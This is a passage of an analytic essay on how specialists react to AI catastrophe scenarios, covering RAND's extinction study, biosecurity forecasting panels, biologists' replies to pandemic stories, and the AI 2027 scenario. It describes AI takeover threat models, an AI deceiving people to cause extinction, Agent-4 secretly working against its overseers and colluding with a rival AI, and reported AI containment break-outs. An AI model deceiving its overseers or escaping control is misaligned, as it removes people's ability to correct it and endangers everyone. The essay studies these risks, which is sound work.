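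Finding enough specialists would be the main difficulty. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two versions would require about 175 people per version. If each person's estimates before and after reading have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier estimate would cut this to about 90 per version, or 360 people for four versions. Those 360 people would cover only one profession reading about one field, so the full design would need several times as many. At Field's response rate, recruiting even 360 participants would take about 3,500 invitations.

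Experiments of this size on experts are possible. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) assigned 525 AI researchers to one of three versions of an imagined project at a technology company where the AI model was believed to have experiences of its own. Support was about one standard deviation higher when the project had safeguards than when it had none. AI researchers are probably easier to recruit for a survey about AI than virologists are, but the study shows that experts will read an imagined case and that changing one feature of it can measurably change their support.

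A smaller trial could compare only the checked scenario and the one whose crucial step fails, dropping the version with no scenario and the one with an incidental mistake. It would miss the most disputed case, in which a specialist finds a trivial mistake and has to decide what to infer about the author. If a trivial mistake lowered belief in AI risk below its level before reading, that result would also be evidence against the theory section's simple model of trust, which rules out such a drop.

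## When specialists are asked to assess a scenario formally

Several teams have asked specialists to assess AI catastrophes, with the outcome defined in advance. One team consisted of sceptics who tried to write the scenario themselves. Nobody has randomly assigned specialists to read a flawed scenario.

### Sceptics write their own scenarios

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the report ABC News cited on nuclear weapons. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the work, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he regarded pandemics and nuclear war as real concerns, "more so than AI doom", and saw little use in forecasts that put a percentage on extinction. He set out with an engineer and a mathematician to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction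 threat to humanity". They reasoned that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread to be wiped out.

A single counterexample would refute that hypothesis, so the sceptics had to try to construct one. They counted only the death of every human being, not the collapse of civilisation. They also asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

Vermeer's team thought the nuclear scenario would probably not cause extinction, because some people would survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI somehow launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that there was "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

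The team found pandemics harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. To cause extinction, an AI would therefore have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not determine whether this was likely but did not rule it out, and Vermeer calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat.

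Geoengineering, here meaning deliberately heating the planet with gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The report called it "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but added that AI's role in causing it was unclear.

In all three scenarios the AI would need the same four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
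- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to succeed
- the ability to keep running once nobody was left to maintain it

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI missing any of the four would fail. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that has them all, perhaps unintentionally.

The four requirements matter more to the general argument than any one of the three scenarios. Refuting the nuclear scenario did not refute the other two, but a specialist who showed that no AI could outlive the people who run its power stations would refute all three.

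The terms of the exercise probably helped to keep the sceptics working on a claim they might otherwise have dismissed. The hypothesis was their own position, so they conceded nothing by taking part. Because they wrote the scenarios themselves, they weren't put off by an outsider's mistakes, and a step that didn't work was a problem to solve rather than a reason to stop reading. Vermeer says the team "swallowed" its scepticism, and he later wrote that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill everyone.

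But this is one team's experience, told by the man who proposed the project, and a virologist or a climate scientist might have objected to steps that the team's scientist, engineer and mathematician accepted. Vermeer still does not support halting AI development, because he thinks the public values its benefits too much. He recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic monitoring and investing in AI safety research, and someone who thinks AI risk is nonsense could support nearly all of these measures.

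In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objected that an advanced AI has no reason to limit itself to the three methods RAND analysed. It also argued that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's 9 million inhabitants. An AI that took control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

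The point about timing is good, because several of the obstacles RAND lists, such as international monitoring, depend on people still being in charge. The Dutch example is weaker, since a German army had already invaded. The objection also replaces three scenarios that specialists can check with one that they can't. A commenter wrote that the Observatory's post "could have done with a concrete example". The Observatory acknowledged that its account was speculative and that calculation would do little to settle the matter.

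RAND's scenarios also leave out catastrophes that nobody intends, such as the one in Critch and Tsimerman's story of machines gradually displacing people. Vermeer says that none of RAND's scenarios could happen by accident.

### A probability for each assumption

RAND's team gave verdicts without probabilities. In its 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. It tied each estimate to a stated assumption about AI. The table gives the median expert's answers.

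| What the experts assumed | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures by AI companies against jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and a law requiring sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The experts thus believed that AI could multiply the danger about fivefold and that these fairly ordinary precautions would remove most of the increase. The generalists gave similar answers.

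Most of the experts expected AI to reach these capabilities between 2030 and 2040. But in April 2025, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the troubleshooting test to OpenAI's o3 model and found that it already matched the best of five teams of virologists, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. AI had probably also reached another of the thresholds, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

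The first two figures in the table are consistent only if the expert thinks AI is unlikely to pass the test in time. If she gave a pass a 20% chance, that alone would contribute 20% of 1.5%, or 0.3%, which is her whole estimate. So an expert who held both figures and then learned that AI had passed should have raised her estimate to about 1.5%, unless the early pass changed her mind about what the test meant.

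A biologist who rejects a pandemic scenario because "AI can't do that" is making a claim about AI rather than biology, and the typical biologist was wrong by five years or more on this test. An author who meets this dismissal can ask which ability the specialist thinks is missing, then check whether an AI system has it. That check does not answer objections to the scenario's biology.

Specialists can also expect too much of AI. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 beginners eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use AI models from the summer of 2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), to predict how many beginners would complete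 all three tasks. The table gives each group's median prediction.

| Who predicted | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages represent about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial cannot rule out a modest benefit from AI. The models it used are also now well over a year old. The virologists overestimated how well beginners would do even without AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard they once found the work. But there were only 17 virologists, so their larger error could partly be due to chance.

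The two studies suggest that specialists underestimated how much AI knew and overestimated how much it would help a beginner do lab work. In mid-2025, a biologist who dismissed a scenario because novices couldn't do the lab work had better evidence than one who dismissed it because AI didn't know enough virology.

Parry and colleagues also asked for the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, the same as the earlier panel's baseline, although AI had passed the virologists' test months before. The two panels were different people, and Parry's question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, which should if anything have raised the answer. Some respondents may not have heard about the test result. Others may have decided that a test AI could pass so early couldn't mean much, which is sometimes a fair inference. An author who persuades specialists to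 name a worrying threshold in advance can't count on them to worry when AI crosses it.

### Percentages without a story

The highest probabilities come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The team, from MIT and the University of Queensland, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks in late 2025. The experts came from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan (2026). The team used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers.

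One risk was "dangerous capabilities", meaning that AI systems acquire abilities such as deception, hacking or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, accidents or the AI having the wrong goals. The experts' average probability of a catastrophe from this source by 2030 was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) if companies and governments carry on as they are, and 12% if they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Even with those efforts, the average was at least 5% for all 24 risks.

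Saeri and colleagues counted an event as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year), or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. On that definition, the experts gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carry on as they are. A virologist who hears that figure without the definition may well picture mass death. Saeri and colleagues contrast it with forecasting tournaments that used a much stricter definition, in one case 800 million deaths, and produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

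They also acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different routes to the same threshold, and different policies when assuming pragmatic efforts. In effect, each expert supplied a private scenario that nobody else could check for mistakes. RAND, by contrast, wrote out the scenario but gave no numerical estimate.

Most of the 272 participants were AI experts rather than domain experts. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes people who manage AI risk at large companies, staff of AI safety institutes, academics and government policymakers. They estimated probabilities only for risks they knew about, but they could all name their three greatest worries from the full list, and the severity and worry rankings differed. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity and 8th as a worry. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's own field may seem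 greater because they come to mind easily. In theory, vivid stories should have the same effect. The rankings may also have differed because the experts had concerns that the severity scale missed.

### Months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier tested whether argument could bring specialists and forecasters closer to agreement. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, reported in 2023, recruited 170 people. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), half were superforecasters and half were subject experts from universities, research labs and think tanks. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with others from their own group and could revise their estimates. Later the two groups exchanged arguments. After months of this, few estimates had changed much, and experts and superforecasters still disagreed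 substantially. *The Returns to Science* nevertheless treats the tournament's forecasts as the best available on biological catastrophes, because so many people with good records had thought about them.

The tournament provides little evidence on whether a good pandemic scenario persuades anyone. The organisers feared that written reasons would spread dangerous ideas, so they kept the questions about catastrophic pathogens out of the main discussions, and participants gave only numbers, before and after. Nielsen's worry about publishing a route to disaster had limited research in practice.

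Evidence may have affected estimates more than argument did. Three months after their first survey, Parry and colleagues told participants the result of the laboratory trial and showed them one another's forecasts. The middle half of the estimates of outbreak risk had originally run from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, and became notably narrower. But participants may simply have moved towards one another's forecasts. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 9 raised it and 30 left it unchanged, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

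### A number or a verdict on the author

These specialists seem very different from Guerrero-Saade, who called the doomsday arguments "sci-fi", and Bremmer, who mocked Coxon's "six weeks on the job". Specialists might give a number when they are handed a defined scenario with conditions, but judge the author when they are handed a dramatic story.

Some of that difference comes from the form of the question, because questionnaires ask experts for percentages and journalists ask them for opinions. Field's AI experts could give both, and they gave ratings but also complained that the author was being dramatic.

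A formal survey can also lead specialists to judge the people who wrote it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part in a survey about AI's future. He objected that it invited "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying a mechanism, and that its scenarios did not make clear what the imagined AI could do or when. This is nearly the opposite of the complaint specialists make about vivid stories. It suggests that specialists stay engaged when they are told clearly what to assume, and that asking them for a number does not make up for unclear assumptions.

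Selection could explain the whole contrast between formal panels and published reactions. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 of 1,000 biologists worry about AI and 800 think the idea silly. If 20% of the worried biologists and 2% of the others accept an invitation to a long forecasting study, the panel will have 40 worried members and 16 dismissive ones. Worried biologists will make up 71% of the panel, compared with 20% of the profession. Most of the people who would have judged the author will have declined the invitation. Published reactions are also selected, because people with strong feelings are more likely to publish them.

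The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was vulnerable to this problem. It included researchers from biosecurity think tanks and people who had attended major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and 83% of the experts reported expertise in biosecurity. The median of 0.3% does not suggest an alarmist panel, but its members may still have been unusually willing to take the question seriously. In the MIT and Queensland study, most of the experts already worked on AI risk or policy.

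Selection explains less of the results within the institute's panel. The typical expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% under one assumption and fell from 1.25% back to 0.4% under another, so the specifics of each scenario mattered to the experts. But people who answer 13 questions about AI capabilities in a row may feel they should vary their answers, and Koehler and colleagues' work on unpacking suggests that naming a capability can make an outcome seem more likely.

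To separate the effect of format from the effect of who takes part, researchers would have to recruit specialists first, then randomly assign them to read the same events as a story or as a list of defined conditions. The study would need to let both groups estimate a probability and say what they thought of the author.

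## How biologists have responded in public

Many of the biologists who argued in public about AI and pandemics in the autumn of 2026 were responding to a story or a headline rather than a questionnaire. One of the stories was *Here's how we're all going to die* (2026) by the economist Noah Smith, published on August 28 and set in 2029. A bright 16-year-old, rejected by a girl he likes, decides that humanity doesn't deserve to live. He finds a Chinese chatbot without working safeguards and asks it for viruses that would kill everyone. The chatbot designs a hundred and finds an unlicensed laboratory that will make and post them. Five of them work. Scientists have vaccines and drugs ready overnight, but most people are already infected. About a tenth of humanity survives, too few to sustain civilisation.

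Smith put the chance of AI-enabled bioterrorism bringing down civilisation at about 10%, "off the top of my head". He thought that if civilisation does end, it will probably end in a way "at least passingly similar" to his story, so his claim did not depend on details such as the teenager. He listed the objections he usually hears: AI will supply vaccines, nature has never produced such a virus, designing one is extremely hard, terrorists lack laboratory experience, and nobody has done it yet. None of them reassured him. On vaccines, he answered that designing one may take hours but getting doses to people takes months, as it did with COVID.

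Claus Wilke, a computational biologist, had replied by September 10, when the blog post *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* quoted him at length. He began by writing that, unlike Smith, he had "actually computationally designed viruses" and that his day job is developing AI systems that design proteins. He could therefore check much of the AI in the story as well as the biology, which few virologists can do.

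Wilke conceded that somebody may one day cause harm with an AI-designed agent, and imagined a toll of hundreds or perhaps a couple of thousand, comparable to a bomb in a busy shopping mall. But he was confident that, for at least a few decades, nobody needs to worry about an attack that kills millions. In his view, people who think AI could design a virus that deadly without long and expensive experiments had left science for "what can only be described as religion".

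The blogger who quoted Wilke was grateful to hear from someone who knows the subject "inside-out", suggested that Smith should stick to economics, and called belief in an AI-made supervirus a form of magical thinking. Wilke had limited his claim to a certain period and made an exception for smaller attacks, and the blogger quoted both qualifications. In this way, a specialist's low opinion of an author can spread to people who would never have noticed a mistake themselves.

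Other biologists joined in after Coxon resigned and Anthropic disclosed on September 10 that it had stopped five sets of users whose work with Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. Wilke was responding to the scenario of a teenager with a chatbot, while others were responding to Anthropic's report, the press coverage of it, or the general idea that AI will kill everyone.

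### From a design to a virus

Several researchers objected that the stories skip the steps between designing a virus on a computer and producing a real one. Business Insider interviewed some of them, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised the article in *多名研究人员称“AI末日论”存在夸大成分* (2026). Anselm Levskaya, a Google engineer who has built DNA synthesisers and worked on engineering viruses, pointed out that somebody has to assemble the design in a laboratory and then screen and test the result at length. Levskaya thinks nobody can simply design a virus's dangerous properties on a computer, because they depend on complicated biology.

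Eric Xing, a computer scientist who heads an AI university in Abu Dhabi, made the same objection and aimed it at the authors, saying that anyone who equates a blueprint with a virus is either lying to get attention or truly ignorant. Most of the others quoted in the article work on AI, computer security or law. An AI expert who doesn't know the biology is trespassing, in Ballantyne's sense, whether they write a pandemic story or dismiss one.

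In Smith's story, the unlicensed laboratory makes the viruses. The story leaves out testing and relies instead on the number of viruses made, since only five of the hundred have to work. If each design independently has a 5% chance of working, at least one will almost certainly work (99.4%). If each has a one in 100,000 chance, the chance that any of the hundred works is 0.1%. If they would all fail for the same reason, a hundred attempts are no better than one. Smith and Levskaya in effect disagree about the success rate, which neither of them stated.

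The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina raised the objection without judging anyone. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), a reprint of her newsletter, she wrote that AI lowers the barriers to knowledge but that physical work with pathogens will remain necessary for the foreseeable future. She said it was an open question how much of the difficulty lies in knowledge and how much in laboratory skill, equipment and time. Her objection leaves one premise of the AI risk argument unsettled without refuting the argument.

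### Killing and spreading

Wilke's main scientific objection was that viruses face a trade-off between how lethal they are and how easily they spread. He compared two kinds of influenza and gave a physical reason why the deadlier one spreads less. He saw no good reason to think AI could get around this trade-off, because scientists have not done the basic research it would require. He added that the virus that kills the most people overall is much less lethal than most of us imagine. He thought COVID was close to the worst case, partly because so many infections were mild enough for people to shrug off.

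If Wilke is right, Smith's ending doesn't work, whoever the villain is. But a ceiling at the level of COVID would still allow millions of deaths, far beyond the threshold in Saeri and colleagues' survey. A reader could accept everything Wilke says about the trade-off and still want strict controls on AI.

Jetelina was less absolute about the trade-off, which she thought was very hard but not impossible to get around. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy and has a doctorate in biostatistical machine learning, went further. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice group, he strongly disagreed with people who call nature the worst bioterrorist. "We can do worse than nature," he said, and pointed out that engineers make materials much stronger than anything found in nature.

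Moulange's comparison shows that natural examples don't set a limit in general. It doesn't show that this particular limit can be overcome, and Wilke had offered a mechanism for it, not just a list of natural viruses. But Wilke's mechanism explains two strains of one virus, which is weak support for a law about every virus anybody could build, and no responsible laboratory will test that law by trying to build an exception.

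### Laboratory rules and motives

In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) objected to scenarios in general. She called "scenario" a euphemism for "speculative historical fiction about pathogens", which in her experience people use when they have no evidence. She then wrote a scenario in which the AI companies are virology laboratories. Their viruses keep escaping and infecting rivals, and eventually a government, while the owners boast about how dangerous their products are. After each leak, an imagined member of the public calls more loudly for outside oversight.

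The joke depends on oversight that most readers of pandemic stories don't know about. Rasmussen stressed that real virologists work under institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules, and are not allowed to take catastrophic risks. An author who writes about a scientist creating a plague unnoticed has probably never dealt with a biosafety committee.

However, rules only restrain people who follow them, and Smith's laboratory is unlicensed. Doctors also disagree about how good the rules are. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, pointed to gaps in American rules on AI, the screening of DNA orders and risky research, and said she was "very, very worried". She and Rasmussen may both be right, because Rasmussen was describing how laboratories like her own operate, while Gounder was describing what the law fails to cover.

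In her parody, Rasmussen also accepts much of what AI safety researchers say. She mocks companies whose systems break out of containment, who play down the damage and who want to regulate themselves. Marks and Coxon made much the same complaints. Rasmussen found the pandemic story ridiculous but the break-outs alarming. A specialist who rejects the scenario, as she did, may still accept the part of the argument that rests on real events.

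Rasmussen and Wilke both questioned motives. Wilke thought fear of superviruses sells newsletter subscriptions, whereas handwashing and vaccination don't. Rasmussen wrote in September that AI people want the public to worry about "imaginary bioweapons" so that nobody examines the safety of their products, and called this an attempt to evade regulation. In *Regulate or die!*, Honigsbaum (2026) quoted her and reported the suspicion that warnings help AI companies justify huge investments before they go public.

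Rasmussen's explanation doesn't fit the facts well. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the five cases in a letter asking the government to regulate the industry. In the same letter he cited the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which is the kind of recklessness she accused the companies of hiding. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, complained that many of Anthropic's examples were "just basic research" with frightening labels. He worried that a company could decide which research is dangerous and shut it down. His worry may well be fair, but it also gives virologists a motive of their own for finding the danger exaggerated.

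Anthropic itself had been fairly cautious. Its report said the cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). The specialists were partly irritated by the headlines, and Andersen blamed the media for the scary names.

Mark Honigsbaum, a historian of pandemics, said twice that he was in no position to judge. He thought the risks were real but easy to over-hype, and noted that making a weapon requires an advanced facility and people willing to work in it. He also wondered whether Amodei had been reading *Biowarfare*, a bestseller by Annie Jacobsen that imagines the release of a weaponised plague. He offered no evidence for this, but readers will probably make similar guesses whenever a warning resembles a thriller.

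| Critic | What the critic rejected | What the critic accepted or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Wilke | Smith's ending, and Smith as a guide to biology | A small attack some day, and a larger one after a few decades |
| Xing | The honesty or knowledge of people who equate a blueprint with a virus | Whether somebody could complete the remaining steps |
| Jetelina | The idea that knowledge alone is enough | Whether AI could lead to weapons on the scale of a pandemic |
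| Andersen | Anthropic's description of its cases, and its right to decide | Whether AI adds to the danger in other cases |
| Rasmussen | Scenarios as evidence, and the motives of AI companies | The need for outside regulation of AI |
| Honigsbaum | The hype | The reality of biological risk |

None of these objections bears on whether people can keep control of AI systems. Aidan Gomez, an AI expert who runs the company Cohere, made the broadest dismissal in the Business Insider article. He thought the debate about existential risk had slid too far into science fiction. The biologists mostly criticized the pandemic scenario and the people describing it, and their readers may not notice how much of the argument they didn't address.

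### Biologists who take the danger seriously

Jason Kaelber, a structural virologist at Rutgers University, criticised both camps in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026). He wrote that fear of a civilisation-ending supervirus leads people to propose unrealistic and destabilising measures, such as bombing data centres. He also named Wilke and another sceptic, David Bellamy, as experts whose dismissiveness "fosters a complacency that leaves us vulnerable".

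Kaelber thinks AI tools already beat experts at some design tasks, which lets moderately skilled people alter existing viruses. He doesn't think AI can invent a virus from nothing or let anyone make one without access to specialised supplies. As evidence, he cites an ordinary commercial project in which a small company used AI models to redesign a harmless virus that cannot copy itself, so that it could deliver medicine where it previously couldn't. He also cites the success rate for proteins designed to attach to a chosen target, which rose from about one in a thousand in 2022 to about half by 2025, so a small team can now make progress cheaply.

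That rate applies to single proteins, and a virus that spreads among people has to do many things at once. But Levskaya and Wilke should find Kaelber's argument hard to dismiss, because Kaelber accepts that somebody has to do the laboratory work and argues that there is now much less of it to do.

His conclusions would still disappoint many who warn about AI. He expects AI to produce cures before it causes harm, and he doubts that slowing the most advanced models would limit biological threats the way it might limit hacking. He thinks the best defence is being able to counter pandemics of viruses we already know. The notes to a podcast interview, *The Real Risk of AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber and Wiley, 2026), describe much of the safety debate as aimed at the wrong targets.

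Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who specialises in engineering evolution, is closer to Smith. In a September post quoted in *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026), he asked colleagues not to "casually assert with confidence" that nothing biological could bring down civilisation. He argued that their failure to see a way doesn't mean there isn't one, "especially if anyone cautious would stay silent". His example was Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 after reading the physicist Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy.

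Rutherford's case is a good warning against specialists' confidence, but it is one example, chosen because he turned out to be wrong. If cautious biologists stay silent, outsiders can't tell whether Esvelt and his circle know of a route to catastrophe or only suspect one. Nielsen had the same difficulty with his "recipe for ruin."

In October, Esvelt (2026) offered more checkable evidence in *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid*. He recalled that the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers on biological weapons, carried on after signing the treaty that banned them, and concealed for decades an outbreak that researchers later linked to a weapons test. This history is a better answer to Rasmussen's point about rules than any invented laboratory could be. Esvelt also argued that defences which work against blind evolution will fail against a competent attacker who can see them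 and design around them. Biologists evidently build scenarios too, since in the same article he reasoned from one reported death at a Siberian plague institute to a "nontrivial chance" of an engineered agent, while allowing that the reports might be inaccurate.

In August, a Stanford team announced that it had used AI to design a synthetic virus unlike any in nature. Guerra (2026) responded in *Newly created viruses are a warning* by calling for layered defences before AI-enabled weapons become undeniably advanced. Nobody seems to have counted how many biologists hold each of these views, but the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected more capable AI to raise the danger considerably, which suggests that positions like Kaelber's are not rare among those who study biosecurity.

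### Objections that evidence has weakened

Sceptics used to say that chatbots tell people only what a search engine could. A stronger objection was that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the bench and can't easily write down. In spring 2025 SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test that the institute's panel had made forecasts about. SecureBio designed it to test hands-on knowledge and made it hard enough to stump expert virologists who could use the internet. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of them.

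The result shocked Jasper Götting, one of the researchers behind the test. He came to think that some of what people call tacit knowledge consists of many separate facts, which a language model can connect without the years of experience a person would need. So AI's lack of laboratory experience is no longer a good enough reason for a virologist to reject a scenario.

She could still cite Active Site's trial, in which AI did not help beginners complete laboratory tasks. Transformer reports that beginners in the trial often named YouTube as their most useful resource. It also reports that when Google and Anthropic had experts try to get dangerous help from their models, the models generally sped up experts but confused novices with flattery, missing detail and poor judgement. The old objection has therefore weakened much more for trained people than for amateurs.

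This suggests that Smith chose the wrong villain. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices, and they would have found a disgruntled virologist with a doctorate more believable. An angry teenager is more frightening, because there are so many of them, and is probably easier for most readers to picture. Active Site's trial doesn't strictly refute the story, because the teenager does no lab work and leaves the skilled steps to the unlicensed laboratory. The question for a specialist is whether such a laboratory exists and would take the order.

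Kaelber's position is also slightly dated. He argued that the key tools for biological design were specialised models, not chatbots. On November 24 OpenAI reported laboratory tests of proteins that its general-purpose GPT-6 models had designed without using any specialised model. If general models become good at this, safeguards on them will matter more than he thought.

In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (September 2026), Smith wanted to make sceptics "properly scared". By December, he and the writer Ramez Naam were arguing from the record of expert forecasts. They cited the mathematician Terence Tao, who predicted in October that AI would probably need until 2050 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which it proved within weeks. They also cited the virology test, which AI had passed years before experts forecast it would. Smith and Naam concluded that society should prepare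 for what AI will be able to do by the time society's defences are ready, not for what it can do today.

They acknowledged that biology is not mathematics. Proofs don't require lab experiments, and the record shows only that specialists misjudge how fast AI improves. That weakens Wilke's "few decades", which is partly a forecast about AI, but neither the record nor the November protein results weaken his trade-off, which is a claim about viruses.

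### The diamondoid bacteria

An older scenario that borrows scientific vocabulary comes from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He considered it a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. The superintelligence would get people to help it build microscopic machines, which he called diamondoid bacteria, and these would spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at once. He said he used nanotechnology as his example because people had already analysed in detail what was physically possible.

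In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), a physicist who writes as titotal looked for the science behind "diamondoid bacteria" and found that the phrase, which sounds like a chemistry term, came from writing about AI risk. The nearest real research, on building diamond-like structures from individual atoms, had involved only a few people and had largely stalled. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham who had worked on testing the idea in the laboratory, had long been sceptical of the grander claims.

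If Yudkowsky's defenders fall back on the chess reply, today's nanotechnology lends the argument little support, though the technical name had suggested otherwise. He could have written that a superintelligence would use some weapon nobody has thought of. Specialists would then have had nothing to check, and the passage would have been much less memorable.

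## How specialists in politics and war have responded in public

Some AI catastrophe stories are as much about governments as about viruses. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo published in April 2025 with four co-authors, including the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. Its plot depends on what China's leaders want, what an American president fears, and whether either side would agree to slow down, so specialists in Chinese politics or war can check much of it.

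### A best guess told as a story

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its AI research. In mid-2026 China merges its AI research into a national effort around the company DeepCent, and in February 2027 Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models. By September OpenBrain's staff have found signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

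The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on because China is only two months behind. Agent-4 designs a successor that wins the American government's trust and secretly makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart. The resulting system kills almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and rebuilds with systems whose reasoning people can read, and humans stay in control.

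The authors call the story their "best guess" and say they aimed for predictive accuracy, while admitting that it is only one of many possible futures. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants role-play a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI governance and dozens on the technology. Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

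The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) called AI 2027 a "detailed fictional scenario". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had read a little of a draft, wrote in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that it was "undeniably vivid" and reminded him of a thriller. Alexander complained in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that many readers had missed the research supplements, which in his view turn a cool story into a serious contribution. The five he lists cover computing power, timelines, the speed of later progress, AI systems' goals and security, but not Chinese politics. For that, the story relies more on the exercises and the reviewers, and a player in the role of China's leader can draw only on what she knows about China.

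The podcasters Rodriguez and Cox put the readership of Kokotajlo's paper in the millions. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said he had read it when Douthat interviewed him in Rome for *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Douthat had interviewed Kokotajlo days earlier for *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

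OpenBrain's leaders reason the same way in the race ending, and everyone dies as a result. Vance may have held this view before he read the story, and he did treat a pause as a real question, but the rivalry with China evidently weighed on him most. By September 2026 he had decided against slowing down. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that he said Americans "should not be scared" and called AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse".

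### What the story has China do

Specialists in Chinese politics have written a great deal about China's AI policy but seem to have published little about *AI 2027* itself, though readers can compare the story with their work. Some of its claims are easy to check, such as that Tianwan is the world's largest nuclear power station. A table of reactors would show whether that is right, and if it is wrong, the story could put its Chinese datacentre at another site without changing the plot.

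The chapter "China Wakes Up" is harder to judge. In it, China's leader, who distrusts software companies, commits to AI only in mid-2026. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already described the leadership's new confidence after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. Leaders invited AI pioneers to high-level Communist Party meetings and encouraged local governments to adopt AI faster. If that counts as waking up, the story was at least a year late. Its authors could reply that they meant waking up to a race for superintelligence, and that Beijing had only woken up to useful software. Since both sides can claim the prediction as a success, it does little for the credibility of either.

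The story next has Beijing pool the country's AI research, until DeepCent's group controls almost half of China's computing power for AI and a single zone receives more than 80% of new chips. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* instead describes provinces rushing to start their own AI projects, duplicating one another's work and wasting money, as they did with solar panels and electric cars. The Party secretary of Guangxi, which matters little to Chinese AI, said his province "cannot be absent". Waste on that scale might prompt a leader to centralise, so this does not refute the story. But the story has Beijing overcome a strong habit within about a year, and a specialist would want to know how.

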